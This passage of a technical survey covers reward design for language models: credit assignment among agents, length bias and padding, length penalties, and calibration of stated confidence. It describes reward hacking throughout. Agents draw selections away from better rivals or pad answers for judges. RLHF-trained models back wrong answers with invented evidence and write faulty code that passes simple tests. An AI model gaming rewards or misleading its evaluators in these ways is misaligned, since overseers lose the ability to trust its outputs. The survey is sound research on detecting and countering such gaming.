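Removing either A or B lowers the score by 0.15, and removing C lowers it by 0.05. These contributions total 0.35, so no agent gets credit for the remaining 0.30. That remainder comes from work that more than one agent could have done. In the extreme case, two agents independently find the correct answer, and both score zero because the team would still have succeeded if either one had been removed.

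The *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory, avoids this by averaging what an agent adds over every possible order in which the agents could join the team one at a time. C joins first in two of the six orders and adds 0.30, second in two and adds 0.10, and last in two and adds 0.05, for an average of 0.15. A and B get 0.25 each, and the three values add up to 0.65.

C has received scores of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.22 for the same work. For a developer deciding whether to keep running C, 0.05 is the relevant figure. The Shapley value is meant to divide the whole result fairly, so it also gives C credit for being able to do work that A and B already cover.

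Yang and colleagues propose Shapley values as a training signal, in a conceptual paper without experiments. They cite three properties: agents with equal effects earn equal credit, an agent with no effect earns zero, and the credits add up to the team's result. They also claim that duplicating another agent's work earns almost nothing, but this does not follow from the formula. If two identical agents would each score 1 alone and still score 1 together, each has a Shapley value of 0.5. Leave-one-out credit gives duplicates nothing, but it also gives nothing to the agent that did the original work.

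Shapley values also take a lot of computation, since three agents form eight possible teams and ten agents form 1,024. Reruns are unstable too, because removing one agent changes what the others write afterwards. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) avoids reruns by working from a single transcript. A language model traces each scored point in the final answer back to the statements that support it, and a Shapley-style formula divides the credit among the agents responsible. If B supplied the key evidence and E turned it directly into the answer, they split the credit, and an agent that only rephrased the evidence gets none. In a medical question-answering test with three agents, the method needed 85.7% fewer model calls than full Shapley values and ranked the agents similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.81.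 It still relies on a model's reading of the transcript, but agents are less likely to gain credit by writing more when the model traces support for a specific point than when it is asked who contributed most.

### Rewarding only the selected agent

In some systems, several agents answer the same question and a program called a router picks one answer to use. Only that answer gets a score. An obvious rule is to reward the agent that wrote it and give the others nothing. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove that this winner-take-all rule is biased. In their example, the router picks agent 1's answer 80% of the time and agent 2's answer 20% of the time, and a correct answer earns 1:

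| Correct answers | Average reward to agent 1 | Agent 1's marginal contribution | Reward taken from agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Agent 1 only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Agent 2 only | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

In every row, agent 1's reward equals its contribution plus the reward agent 2 loses by not being the only choice. When both are correct, agent 1 earns 0.8 for being picked, although the system would do just as well without it.

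The general proof is short. Let U_i be the average reward that arrives when the router picks agent i. The system's average reward, J, is the sum of these terms over all agents. Winner-take-all training changes agent i in the direction that raises U_i fastest, whereas the right direction is the one that raises J fastest. The bias is therefore

direction for U_i − direction for J = −(direction for the sum of all other agents' U)

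An agent can raise U_i by drawing selections away from a better competitor, for instance by writing in a style that the router is more likely to select. The bias disappears if the router's choice does not depend on the answers, since an agent then cannot affect its rivals' chances.

Giving every agent the system's full reward removes the bias, but each agent's reward then also reflects the luck of the others. Ben-Gal and Tong show that subtracting a baseline can reduce this noise. If the baseline does not depend on the agent's own output, subtracting it leaves the average direction of training unchanged. One such baseline is the score the system would have got without the agent, and subtracting it gives the agent's marginal contribution.

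In practice that score has to be estimated, and the estimate can add more noise than it removes. With a router that had learned to prefer some agents, updates based on estimated contributions were 1.9 times as noisy as those based on the shared reward early in training, and 15.4 times as noisy later. Updates based on exact contributions would have been less noisy than those based on the shared reward at both stages, but calculating exact contributions required grading every answer. A modified estimate produced 0.73 times the noise of the shared reward, but 1.92 times under GRPO's group normalisation.

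With three agents solving school mathematics problems, training on each of the unbiased signals raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, with no reliable difference between the signals. But with nine agents, those trained on estimated contributions beat those trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. Faster training also harmed them less. At one learning rate, 4 of the 10 agents trained on the shared reward ended more than 5 points below where they had started, compared with none of the 10 trained on estimated contributions.

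The nine-agent experiment does not test the bias, however, because its router picked answers at random, which made winner-take-all unbiased. Its results there were not reliably different from those of contribution credit. The evidence on bias comes from the proof and from eight small simulated systems, where winner-take-all ended below the shared reward every time.

Marginal credit also has the faults of the score it uses. If the judge in the first example rated the answer 0.65 instead of 0.60 only because C had padded it, C would get 0.05 of marginal credit for padding. A valid baseline cannot fix a gameable score, because it leaves the average direction of training unchanged.

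One small experiment seems to suggest otherwise. In *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a student project for a Stanford course, Park trained teams of three agents to write code. A weaker model scored the work without running any tests. On new tasks, that score exceeded the true pass rate by 0.25 both when all agents shared it and when the weak model graded each agent separately, but by only 0.03 when each agent's reward was the change its own part made to the score. Park used one pair of models, five training runs per reward rule and 50 test tasks. The training used group normalisation and conversations in which agents respond to one another, so the theorem does not strictly apply. The experiment is worth repeating on a larger scale, but its result is weak support for using counterfactual credit as a defence against gaming.

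### Improvement and information

When agents revise their answers over several rounds, the previous round provides a ready-made baseline. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, study agents that each consult one peer per round and then answer again. If s_t is the quality of the answer after round t, the improvement reward is s_t − s_(t−1). An agent that was right and stays right therefore earns zero, although the consultation did no harm and may have confirmed a good answer. The paper's remedy is to average the improvement with the new score:

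blended reward = ½ × [(s_t − s_(t−1)) + s_t]

| Before and after | Improvement reward | Blended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then correct | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, then correct | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, then wrong | −1 | −0.5 |

When an agent's answer is already correct, keeping it earns 1 point more than changing it to a wrong one, under both the pure improvement reward and the blend. The blend matters when training compares rewards across different starting points. Choi and colleagues use it to train a small program that chooses which peer to consult, while the language models stay fixed. The program doesn't know whether the current answer is correct, so under the pure improvement reward, a reliable peer would look useless if agents mostly consulted it when they were already right.

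The blend would be riskier if training also shaped the first answer, because starting wrong and then correcting the error earns 1, while being right throughout earns 0.5. Under the pure improvement reward, this gap is 1, so the blend halves the incentive to start badly but does not remove it. Both rewards also credit the peer with any correction the agent would have made alone on a second attempt.

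*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) rewards individual messages for what they tell the listeners. The agents must choose the best of four options, and each sees only part of a table of ratings. Because the table has known rules, a program can calculate exactly how likely each option is to be the best, given what an agent knows. A message that raises the probability of the correct option from ¼ to ½ for two listeners earns two bits, one for each doubling. Repeating something everyone knows earns nothing, and each statement carries a small penalty. Invented ratings are also penalized, even if they happen to point to the correct option.

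The researchers then tested the models on seven other collaborative tasks. Average scores were 3.0 to 3.6 points higher, depending on the model, than after training on the team's final result alone. In conversations from three of the tasks, agents ignored their teammates' input less often than before training but still repeated steps at the same rate, about 85%. The method works because the program has access to the whole table, and there is no obvious equivalent of the method for open-ended work.

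### What silence earns

Suppose C could also have stayed silent, leaving the team with its answer of 0.60:

| Score | C stays silent | C contributes | Gain from contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared team reward | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Marginal contribution | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Improvement on 0.60 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Blended reward | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Shapley value | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
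| Judge's credit | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Training responds to how much an agent gains by contributing, and that gain is 0.05 under each of the first four scores, even though the shared reward gives a lot to a silent agent. If developers subtracted 0.10 for the computing and reading time that C's contribution took, these four scores would correctly favour silence, but the Shapley value and the judge's credit would still favour contributing.

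An agent that stays silent gets no reward under winner-take-all, because the router has no answer from it to pick. It also gets no reward under the information reward, but repetition scores even lower. A blank research proposal would presumably lose every comparison of predicted citations. Under an acceptance score, withholding a suggestion adds nothing to the number kept, but it raises the share kept if the user would have rejected that suggestion.

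An agent has more reason to stay silent when contributing can lower its score. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' formula with η = 0.1, an agent that has a credibility of 0.50 and is credited with a third of the answer rises to about 0.52 if the answer is good (r = 1) and drops to about 0.48 if it is bad (r = −1). A silent agent with no credited contribution stays at 0.50 either way. An agent can therefore protect its score by staying silent on a question that the team will probably get wrong, even if its attempt would have made a correct answer more likely.

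## Verbosity and rewards that pay for length

Agents can avoid losing points by staying silent, but training from human feedback has more often pushed language models towards longer answers. Raters may prefer longer answers, a reward model trained on their choices may learn to reward length itself, and the policy may then add words to raise its score. Researchers often call all of this "length bias", but only the policy's behaviour is gaming, and the earlier steps do not make it inevitable. Raters may choose longer answers because they contain more content, and a reward model that overrates length does not affect any answers until someone trains a policy on its scores.

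### From raters' choices to longer answers

The first detailed evidence comes from *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which tracked answer length through the whole training process of a small model, Llama-7B, using three sets of paired answers. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote one reply to a prompt that asked for help and another to a prompt that discouraged it, and the first counted as preferred without being rated.

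| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain found at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The preference for length in the data was mild, but the reward models' scores followed length closely. WebGPT's labels had the weakest preference for length, yet its reward model's scores had the strongest correlation with it. That reward model matched the raters' choices only 61.5% of the time, little better than a rule that always picks the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues found that each reward model predicted close to even odds on most training pairs. Its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length, because quality was much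 harder to learn from these pairs.

The researchers sorted replies into bands of 20 tokens and compared the average reward within each band before and after training. This let them measure how much of the reward gain came from higher scores at the same length. Suppose that 80% of replies are short at first, with an average reward of 2, and 20% are long, with an average of 4. The overall average is 2.4. If training reverses the shares and each kind of reply also scores 0.1 more, the average rises to 3.7. Only 0.1 of the 1.3-point gain, or 8%, comes from higher scores at the same length. On WebGPT, higher scores at the same length accounted for 0.02 of the 0.82-point gain. The starting model's Stack answers were already near the length limit, which left less to gain from writing more.

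Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with one that ignored content:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The length-only reward gives a 117-token reply 0.75 on WebGPT, where the target is 156 tokens. Policies trained on this reward beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, while policies trained on the learned rewards did so in 58%, 58% and 63%. The language models that judged these comparisons may have favoured length, but that can't fully explain the results. Choosing the longest of eight replies from the starting model produced longer replies on average than the length-trained policies did on WebGPT and RLCD, yet these won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty prevented repetitive filler, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with description. The experiment therefore shows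 that the learned rewards added little beyond length, but it doesn't show that all the added length was useless.

The KL penalty restrains length to some extent. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a model to summarise Reddit posts with and without it. The summaries averaged 51 tokens with the penalty and 220 without, and GPT-4 preferred the short ones 58% to 42%. But a stronger penalty doesn't reliably shorten answers. When Singhal and colleagues tripled it, WebGPT answers shrank from 230 tokens to 120, while RLCD answers grew from 94 to 97.

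### The same growth without a reward model

*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. It adjusts the policy directly on the raters' pairs, making the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so, relative to the starting model. In effect, the policy becomes its own reward model, with an implicit reward of

β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

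Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that verbosity also grows under DPO, which trains without a separate reward model. In a dataset of conversations rated by people for helpfulness and harmlessness, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average as either. Training had amplified a four-token difference into lengths far beyond those in the data, which fits the extremal form of Goodhart's law. A smaller β, which lets the policy move further from its starting point, made the answers even longer.

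### Length that comes from the loss

Answers can also grow longer when the reward doesn't favor length. The standard version of GRPO, a training algorithm that compares replies within a group, divides each reply's loss by its number of tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that this makes the penalty per token smaller for long wrong answers than for short ones.

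Suppose a group contains two correct and two wrong answers, with rewards of 1 and 0. After normalisation, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If the wrong answers have 100 and 1,000 tokens, the weights on their tokens are as follows:

| Wrong answer | Weight per token, dividing by its own length | Weight per token, dividing by a constant 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | −0.01 | −0.001 |
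| 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −0.001 |

Under the standard rule, each token of the long answer receives a tenth of the penalty. Training therefore discourages short wrong answers more strongly than long ones, so the policy's wrong answers grow longer. Correct answers have the opposite effect, because each token of a short correct answer receives a larger boost. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) therefore argues that hard training questions, which produce more wrong attempts, favour longer responses. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect responses than when it used only correct ones, which supports the role of wrong answers.

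Liu and colleagues found the same division in five public code libraries for PPO, an older algorithm whose formula does not include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every block of text has the same length. The division in the loss may also explain some of the steady growth in the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers during reinforcement learning, which many researchers took as a sign of emerging reasoning ability.

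This kind of growth does not count as gaming under the practical test, because changing the reward, even to a perfect answer checker, would not remove it.

### Padding in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their working, often thousands of tokens of it, before they answer. If training rewards only a correct final answer, those tokens carry no penalty. For example, if 2,000 tokens of working give 80% accuracy and 4,000 give 80.5%, the longer version earns more reward on average. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this inefficiency from the padding that exploits a biased reward model. In the inefficient case, the checker scores correctness accurately, but the reward doesn't account for time and computing.

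Wang and colleagues describe reward models that score individual reasoning steps and favour longer ones even when the logic is the same. They also describe "stalling tokens", repeated thoughts and pointless self-corrections that models produce when their rewards favour dense, consistent-looking reasoning.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) measured how much models keep reasoning after they reach their final answer. At each step, the researchers asked for a trial answer and noted when it first matched the model's final one. Across five reasoning models, 41% to 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that point, and the models spent them on checking, rephrasing and deriving the result again. These tokens were not necessarily all wasted, because the method looks back from the final answer and counts a check as redundant whenever it confirms the result, even if it might have caught an error.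 The match also doesn't show whether the answer was correct.

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises with reasoning length and then falls, and that incorrect answers tend to have longer reasoning than correct ones. The second pattern is weak evidence that length causes errors, because hard questions tend to produce both long reasoning and mistakes. The survey's examples from trivial problems are more telling, because reasoning models wrote tens or even hundreds of times as much as non-reasoning models for a marginal gain.

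### Judges and reward models in 2026

Recent studies disagree about how much AI judges still favour length, partly because they measure different things. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four judges to compare the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, although it was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When the researchers held each summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the average gap was about one word and the longer summary won 57%.

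*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no verbosity bias. Among the 21 judges it tested on a set of chat questions called MT-Bench, the highest verbosity score was 0.010, for GPT-4o mini, which Zarei and colleagues also used as a judge. Zarei and colleagues counted every win by a longer summary, even when the longer summary may have been better. The MT-Bench test used one rubric and one fixed way of measuring length differences, and the paper warns against generalising from it.

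A cleaner approach varies filler and content separately, as *Judging the Judges* (2026) did with five judges. Some pairs contained an answer and a padded version of it, and others contained a complete answer and a truncated one. All five judges picked the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. But three favoured length regardless of content, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o penalised the filler. A judge that often picks the longer answer may therefore be rewarding completeness, and only the filler pairs show whether it also rewards padding.

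Some reward models now have the opposite bias and favor concise answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how well five reward models could tell correct solutions to school mathematics problems from incorrect ones when the correct solution was concise and when it was verbose. A model built on DeBERTa, an older language model, was right 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. The other four models did better when the correct solution was concise. The largest gap was in an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, which was right 81.2% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. A correction for length bias raised the 56.2% to 75.5%. Adding a length penalty to this model, on the assumption that it favored long answers, would make its errors worse.

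### Telling padding from useful length

A longer answer may include evidence, a step or a warning that a shorter one leaves out, so longer answers and higher scores do not prove that a model is gaming the reward. A developer can learn more by comparing answers of similar length from before and after training, using a measure of quality other than the reward. If the trained model's answers are still better, it has learned something besides writing more. If they are no better, the improvement came from length, though the extra text may still have been useful to readers.

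Matching lengths takes some care, because models are poor at keeping to a word count. In Zarei and colleagues' study, between 7% and 60% of first drafts came within 10% of the target length, depending on the model. The researchers used a program to count the words and return each failed draft to the model with the size of the error until the length was within that range. After 100 attempts, only 4 of the 800 summaries were still outside it.

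An editor can test whether repetition adds anything to an answer by cutting it and having experts grade both versions without knowing which is which. If the short version is as good, the deleted words were padding. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a related automated test, ConCISE, which compresses an answer in several ways and uses a language model to check whether the meaning and the named facts survive. The model may miss a qualification that matters to an expert, so people should still check answers on medicine or law.

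For reasoning, researchers can cut the working short. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) stops a recorded chain of reasoning after each step and has the model answer several times from that point. The shortest stretch that gives the highest accuracy is the reference length. With invented figures, a chain might give these results:

| Reasoning kept | Correct answers |
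|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 20% |
| 500 tokens | 70% |
| 1,000 tokens | 90% |
| 2,000 tokens | 80% |

Here, the first 1,000 tokens raise accuracy by 70 percentage points, while the next 1,000 double the length and lower accuracy by 10 points. But nobody could have known the best stopping point in advance, and stopping every chain at 1,000 tokens might lower accuracy on harder questions. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise marks where a correct answer first appears without treating everything after it as redundant.

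These tests show whether words are useful. Whether useless words count as gaming still depends on whether changing the reward would remove them.

### Length penalties

The most direct way to counter a reward for length is to subtract a penalty for each word or token. Suppose a reward model scores three versions of a medical answer, 100, 200 and 300 words long. The first 100 words contain the main advice, worth 6 points. The next 100 warn of a drug interaction, worth 2 more. The last 100 only repeat the advice, but the reward model still gives them 1 point.

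| Words | True quality | Reward, no penalty | Penalty of 0.5 per 100 words | Penalty of 1.5 | Penalty of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 6 | 5.5 | 4.5 | **3.5** |
| 200 | 8 | 8 | 7.0 | **5.0** | 3.0 |
| 300 | 8 | **9** | **7.5** | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The penalty removes the padding and keeps the warning only if it is between 1 and 2 points per 100 words. At 0.5 points, padding still raises the score, and at 2.5 the penalty removes the warning too. Above 6 points, even the main advice would lose more points than it earned, so an empty reply would score highest, at zero. If the warning were worth 0.8 points instead of 2, no penalty would work, because any penalty high enough to remove the padding would already have removed the warning.

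In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, a length penalty stopped the reward from rising on two of the three datasets. On RLCD, it shortened answers from 94 tokens to 72, but the shorter answers beat those from ordinary training only 44% of the time.

Group normalisation makes the length penalty harder to set. Li and colleagues point out that a subtracted penalty affects training even when the task reward is the same for every reply. Suppose four replies to a difficult problem are all wrong and have 400, 500, 500 and 600 tokens. Their rewards differ only by the penalty, and normalisation gives the shortest reply an advantage of +1.41 and the longest −1.41, however small the penalty per token. The agent therefore learns to write less on problems that may need more work.

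Li and colleagues instead multiply the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

new reward = reward × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

With α = 1, a correct answer of average length keeps half its reward, and one twice as long keeps a third. A wrong answer earns zero at any length, so the agent gains nothing by failing briefly. Because the formula uses the group's average, it also allows longer answers to harder prompts. It needs rewards of zero or more, since a longer reply would bring a negative reward closer to zero. Li and colleagues compared the method with others on two mathematics tests, of which AIME 2024 is much the harder:

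| Training | AIME 2024 score | Tokens | MATH500 score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no length control | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Limit of 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Limit of 8,000 tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| Subtracted penalty on correct answers only, weight 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
| Multiplied factor | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

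The 4,000-token limit removed three-quarters of the text on MATH500 and barely lowered the score, but it lowered the AIME score by 8.5 points. Much of the length was unnecessary on MATH500, the easier test, but useful on AIME. The subtracted penalty kept its AIME score but lost nearly 27 points on MATH500. The multiplied factor scored best on both tests, though these results come from its inventors, and it still needs a well-chosen α. Li and colleagues calibrate the factor's strength because too strong a factor could give the best replies in a group a negative advantage.

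### Separating length from quality

If a reward model overrates length, its developers can try to fix the model instead of penalizing the policy for long answers. One way is to balance the training pairs, so that the preferred answer is longer by a given amount as often as it is shorter by that amount. Singhal and colleagues had one clear success with this, on Stack, where the trained policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 before training, and won 57% of comparisons against answers from ordinary training. But on WebGPT, balancing cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance, and on RLCD its scores remained almost as correlated with length as before.

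*ODIN* (2024) gives the reward model two outputs, or heads, one for quality and one for length. During training, the sum of the two has to predict the raters' choices. An extra term in the loss pushes the length head's scores towards a perfect correlation with token count and the quality head's towards none:

length loss = |correlation(quality score, length)| − correlation(length score, length)

A further term keeps the two heads from relying on the same internal features. The developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality score alone.

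A rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on new pairs slipped only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight college students, comparing answers of similar length, preferred those from policies trained with the quality head. But the overall accuracy hides an imbalance:

| Reward model | Accuracy when raters chose the longer answer | Accuracy when raters chose the shorter answer |
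|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Quality head only | 82.4% | 45.4% |

Even with no correlation between its scores and length, the quality head was wrong more than half the time when raters chose the shorter answer. Zero correlation is also a questionable goal, since better answers to some questions are longer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites results by Bu and colleagues in which balancing the data and using two heads each lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters preferred the longer response.

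Shen and colleagues use two models instead of two heads. A small model, trained at a higher learning rate on text blurred with random noise, picks up crude signals such as length. Training the main model alongside it reduces the main model's need to rely on those signals, and the developers later discard the small model. In one test, answers grew from 513 tokens to 689 with ordinary training and to 586 with this method. Human raters preferred this method's answers to those from ordinary training 57% of the time, counting ties as half a win. The main model's scores still correlated with length, and Shen and colleagues say the method eases the bias but may not remove it.

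### A length term in preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model to repair, so Park and colleagues put the price of length into its loss. For each pair, DPO computes a margin, the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and training pushes the margin up. The new term adds

α × (length of preferred answer − length of rejected answer)

to the margin. If the preferred answer is longer, the margin starts out larger and the pair has less influence on training. If the preferred answer is shorter, the pair has more influence. With α = 0.01 and a difference of 100 tokens, the term is +1 or −1. At the start of training, a pair's influence is then 0.27 if the preferred answer is longer and 0.73 if it is shorter, compared with 0.5 under ordinary DPO.

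The change kept average lengths much closer to the starting model's. At similar average lengths, policies trained with the term and a small β had win rates nearly 20% higher on conversations, and nearly 15% higher on summaries, than policies trained with ordinary DPO and a large β. So the term let the policy move further from the starting model without making its responses much longer. However, it penalizes useful and useless tokens equally, and the developer has to choose α for each dataset.

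### Length-controlled evaluation

Length also distorts the tests that developers use to compare finished models. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with a baseline model's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that asking the baseline model for more detail raised its win rate against its own normal answers from 50% to 64.3%. Asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

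The correction fits a statistical model to the judge's decisions. This model predicts the probability of a win from the two models' general quality, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length. The correction then sets the length difference to zero and recalculates the probability. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes answers that are longer by one standard deviation of the length differences. If the length coefficient is 1, the win rate of the model with longer answers is 68% before the correction and 50% after it.

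With the correction, the same prompt changes moved the baseline model's win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous models' answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but the improvement was just short of conventional statistical significance.

The length correction can itself be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where they were much better than the baseline's and of similar length. The statistical model attributed the losses to brevity, so the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Restricting the length coefficient reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected 3.7%. The method also estimates what would happen if both answers had the same length, which is the wrong comparison when one model's answers are longer because they include evidence that readers need.

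### Correcting the loss

None of these measures addresses the extra length caused by the loss. To address it, Liu and colleagues propose Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation and divides by a constant instead of each reply's length. Every token in the 100-token and 1,000-token wrong answers then gets the same weight. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, also weights all tokens equally, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists seven more methods that don't divide by length.

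Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with standard GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. Under standard GRPO, they kept growing after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO restrained this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter on the test problems, with no loss of reasoning performance. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends Dr. GRPO when responses get longer but accuracy does not improve.

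When every token has equal weight, the 1,000-token answer has ten times the total weight of the 100-token one, so a few rambling replies can dominate an update. *λ-GRPO* (2025) calls such fixed weightings partial, heuristic remedies and proposes learning the weights during training. No weighting of tokens will help if the reward itself increases with length.

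## Confidence, shown and reported

Readers judge an answer partly by how sure its author seems, and an agent can convey confidence in two ways. *Displayed confidence* is how sure an output sounds or looks, through a firm tone, technical vocabulary or a row of citations. *Reported confidence* is the probability the agent gives that its answer is correct, such as 70%. The two can differ, as when an answer sounds authoritative but the agent reports only 50% confidence in it.

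Displayed and reported confidence also invite different kinds of gaming. Displaying confidence raises an agent's score when the scorer takes assurance as a sign of knowledge. Reported confidence is a number, so a program can compare it with the outcome and reward the agent for reporting accurately. But an agent can give an answer that is certain to be wrong and report 0% confidence, which makes the report perfectly accurate.

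### How assurance comes to pay

Raters who cannot check the facts can have good reason to favour an assured answer. Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct, and that it sounds assured in 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. An assured answer is then correct 67% of the time, and a hesitant one 25% of the time. A reward model trained on these raters' choices learns to score assured answers higher. Training the model on that reward then makes all its answers sound assured. It knows no more than before, so its assured answers are now correct only half the time, and readers can no longer use tone to judge whether an answer is correct. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law, with knowledge as the shared cause of an assured tone and a correct answer.

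In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training from human feedback makes errors harder to spot. The models answered questions about long passages and wrote computer programs. People had between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether each output was correct, and the researchers compared these verdicts with the known answers. After training, the models convinced people more often but were no more accurate. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task and 18.3 on the programming task. Beyond a firm tone, the models had learned to back wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

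Reward models can have a similar weakness. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models favoured responses with high stated confidence, regardless of quality. Stated confidence could raise the score just as a confident tone could, because nothing compared it with the outcome. They tried two remedies. The first trained the reward model on responses with confidence scores attached, to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. The second adjusted the reward during training, so that high confidence raised the reward for responses that scored above the recent average and lowered it for those that scored below. Both reduced calibration error in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and performance stayed close to that of ordinary training. But both rely on preferences to decide which responses are good, so a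 wrong answer that the reward model scores highly would get an even higher reward if the agent stated it with high confidence.

Tone is harder to correct than a stated confidence score, because a developer first has to decide how sure a sentence sounds. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues in which a second model acts as a listener and infers how confident a response is. The first model's reward depends on that inference.

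The experiments by Wen and Leng and their colleagues date from 2024, and the effects may be larger or smaller in current models. More recent work has found models reporting too much confidence even when they were trained without raters or a reward model.

### Measuring calibration

An agent is *calibrated* if its reported confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A common measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error*. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bands by reported confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. Suppose an agent gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are correct, and 40 answers at 50% confidence, of which 20 are correct. The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the error is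 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09.

Calibrated confidence reports can still be useless for deciding which answers to check. This agent got 65 of its 100 answers right, so it could report 65% every time and have zero calibration error, but a user couldn't tell from those reports which answers were more likely to be wrong. Researchers therefore also measure how well the reports separate correct answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher reported confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

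Both measures need many answers, but a training reward has to score each answer separately. A *proper scoring rule* is a score whose expected value is highest when the agent reports its true probability of being correct. Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. Suppose an agent's penalty is the distance between its reported probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If its true chance of being correct is 30%, reporting 30% brings a penalty of 0.7 when it is correct and 0.3 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.42. Reporting zero brings an average penalty of 0.30, so the rule rewards the agent for understating its confidence.

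The *Brier score* squares the distance. As a reward for a report c, it is

Brier reward = −(c − outcome)²

If the true probability of being correct is p, its expected value is

−(c − p)² − p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when c = p. If the answer has a 30% chance of being correct, an honest report has an expected reward of −0.21, compared with −0.30 for a report of zero and −0.57 for a report of 90%.

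### Overconfidence under a correctness reward

When a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the agent's expected reward is its probability of being correct, whatever confidence it reports. An agent that guesses therefore earns the same reward whether it claims to be certain or admits it is guessing.

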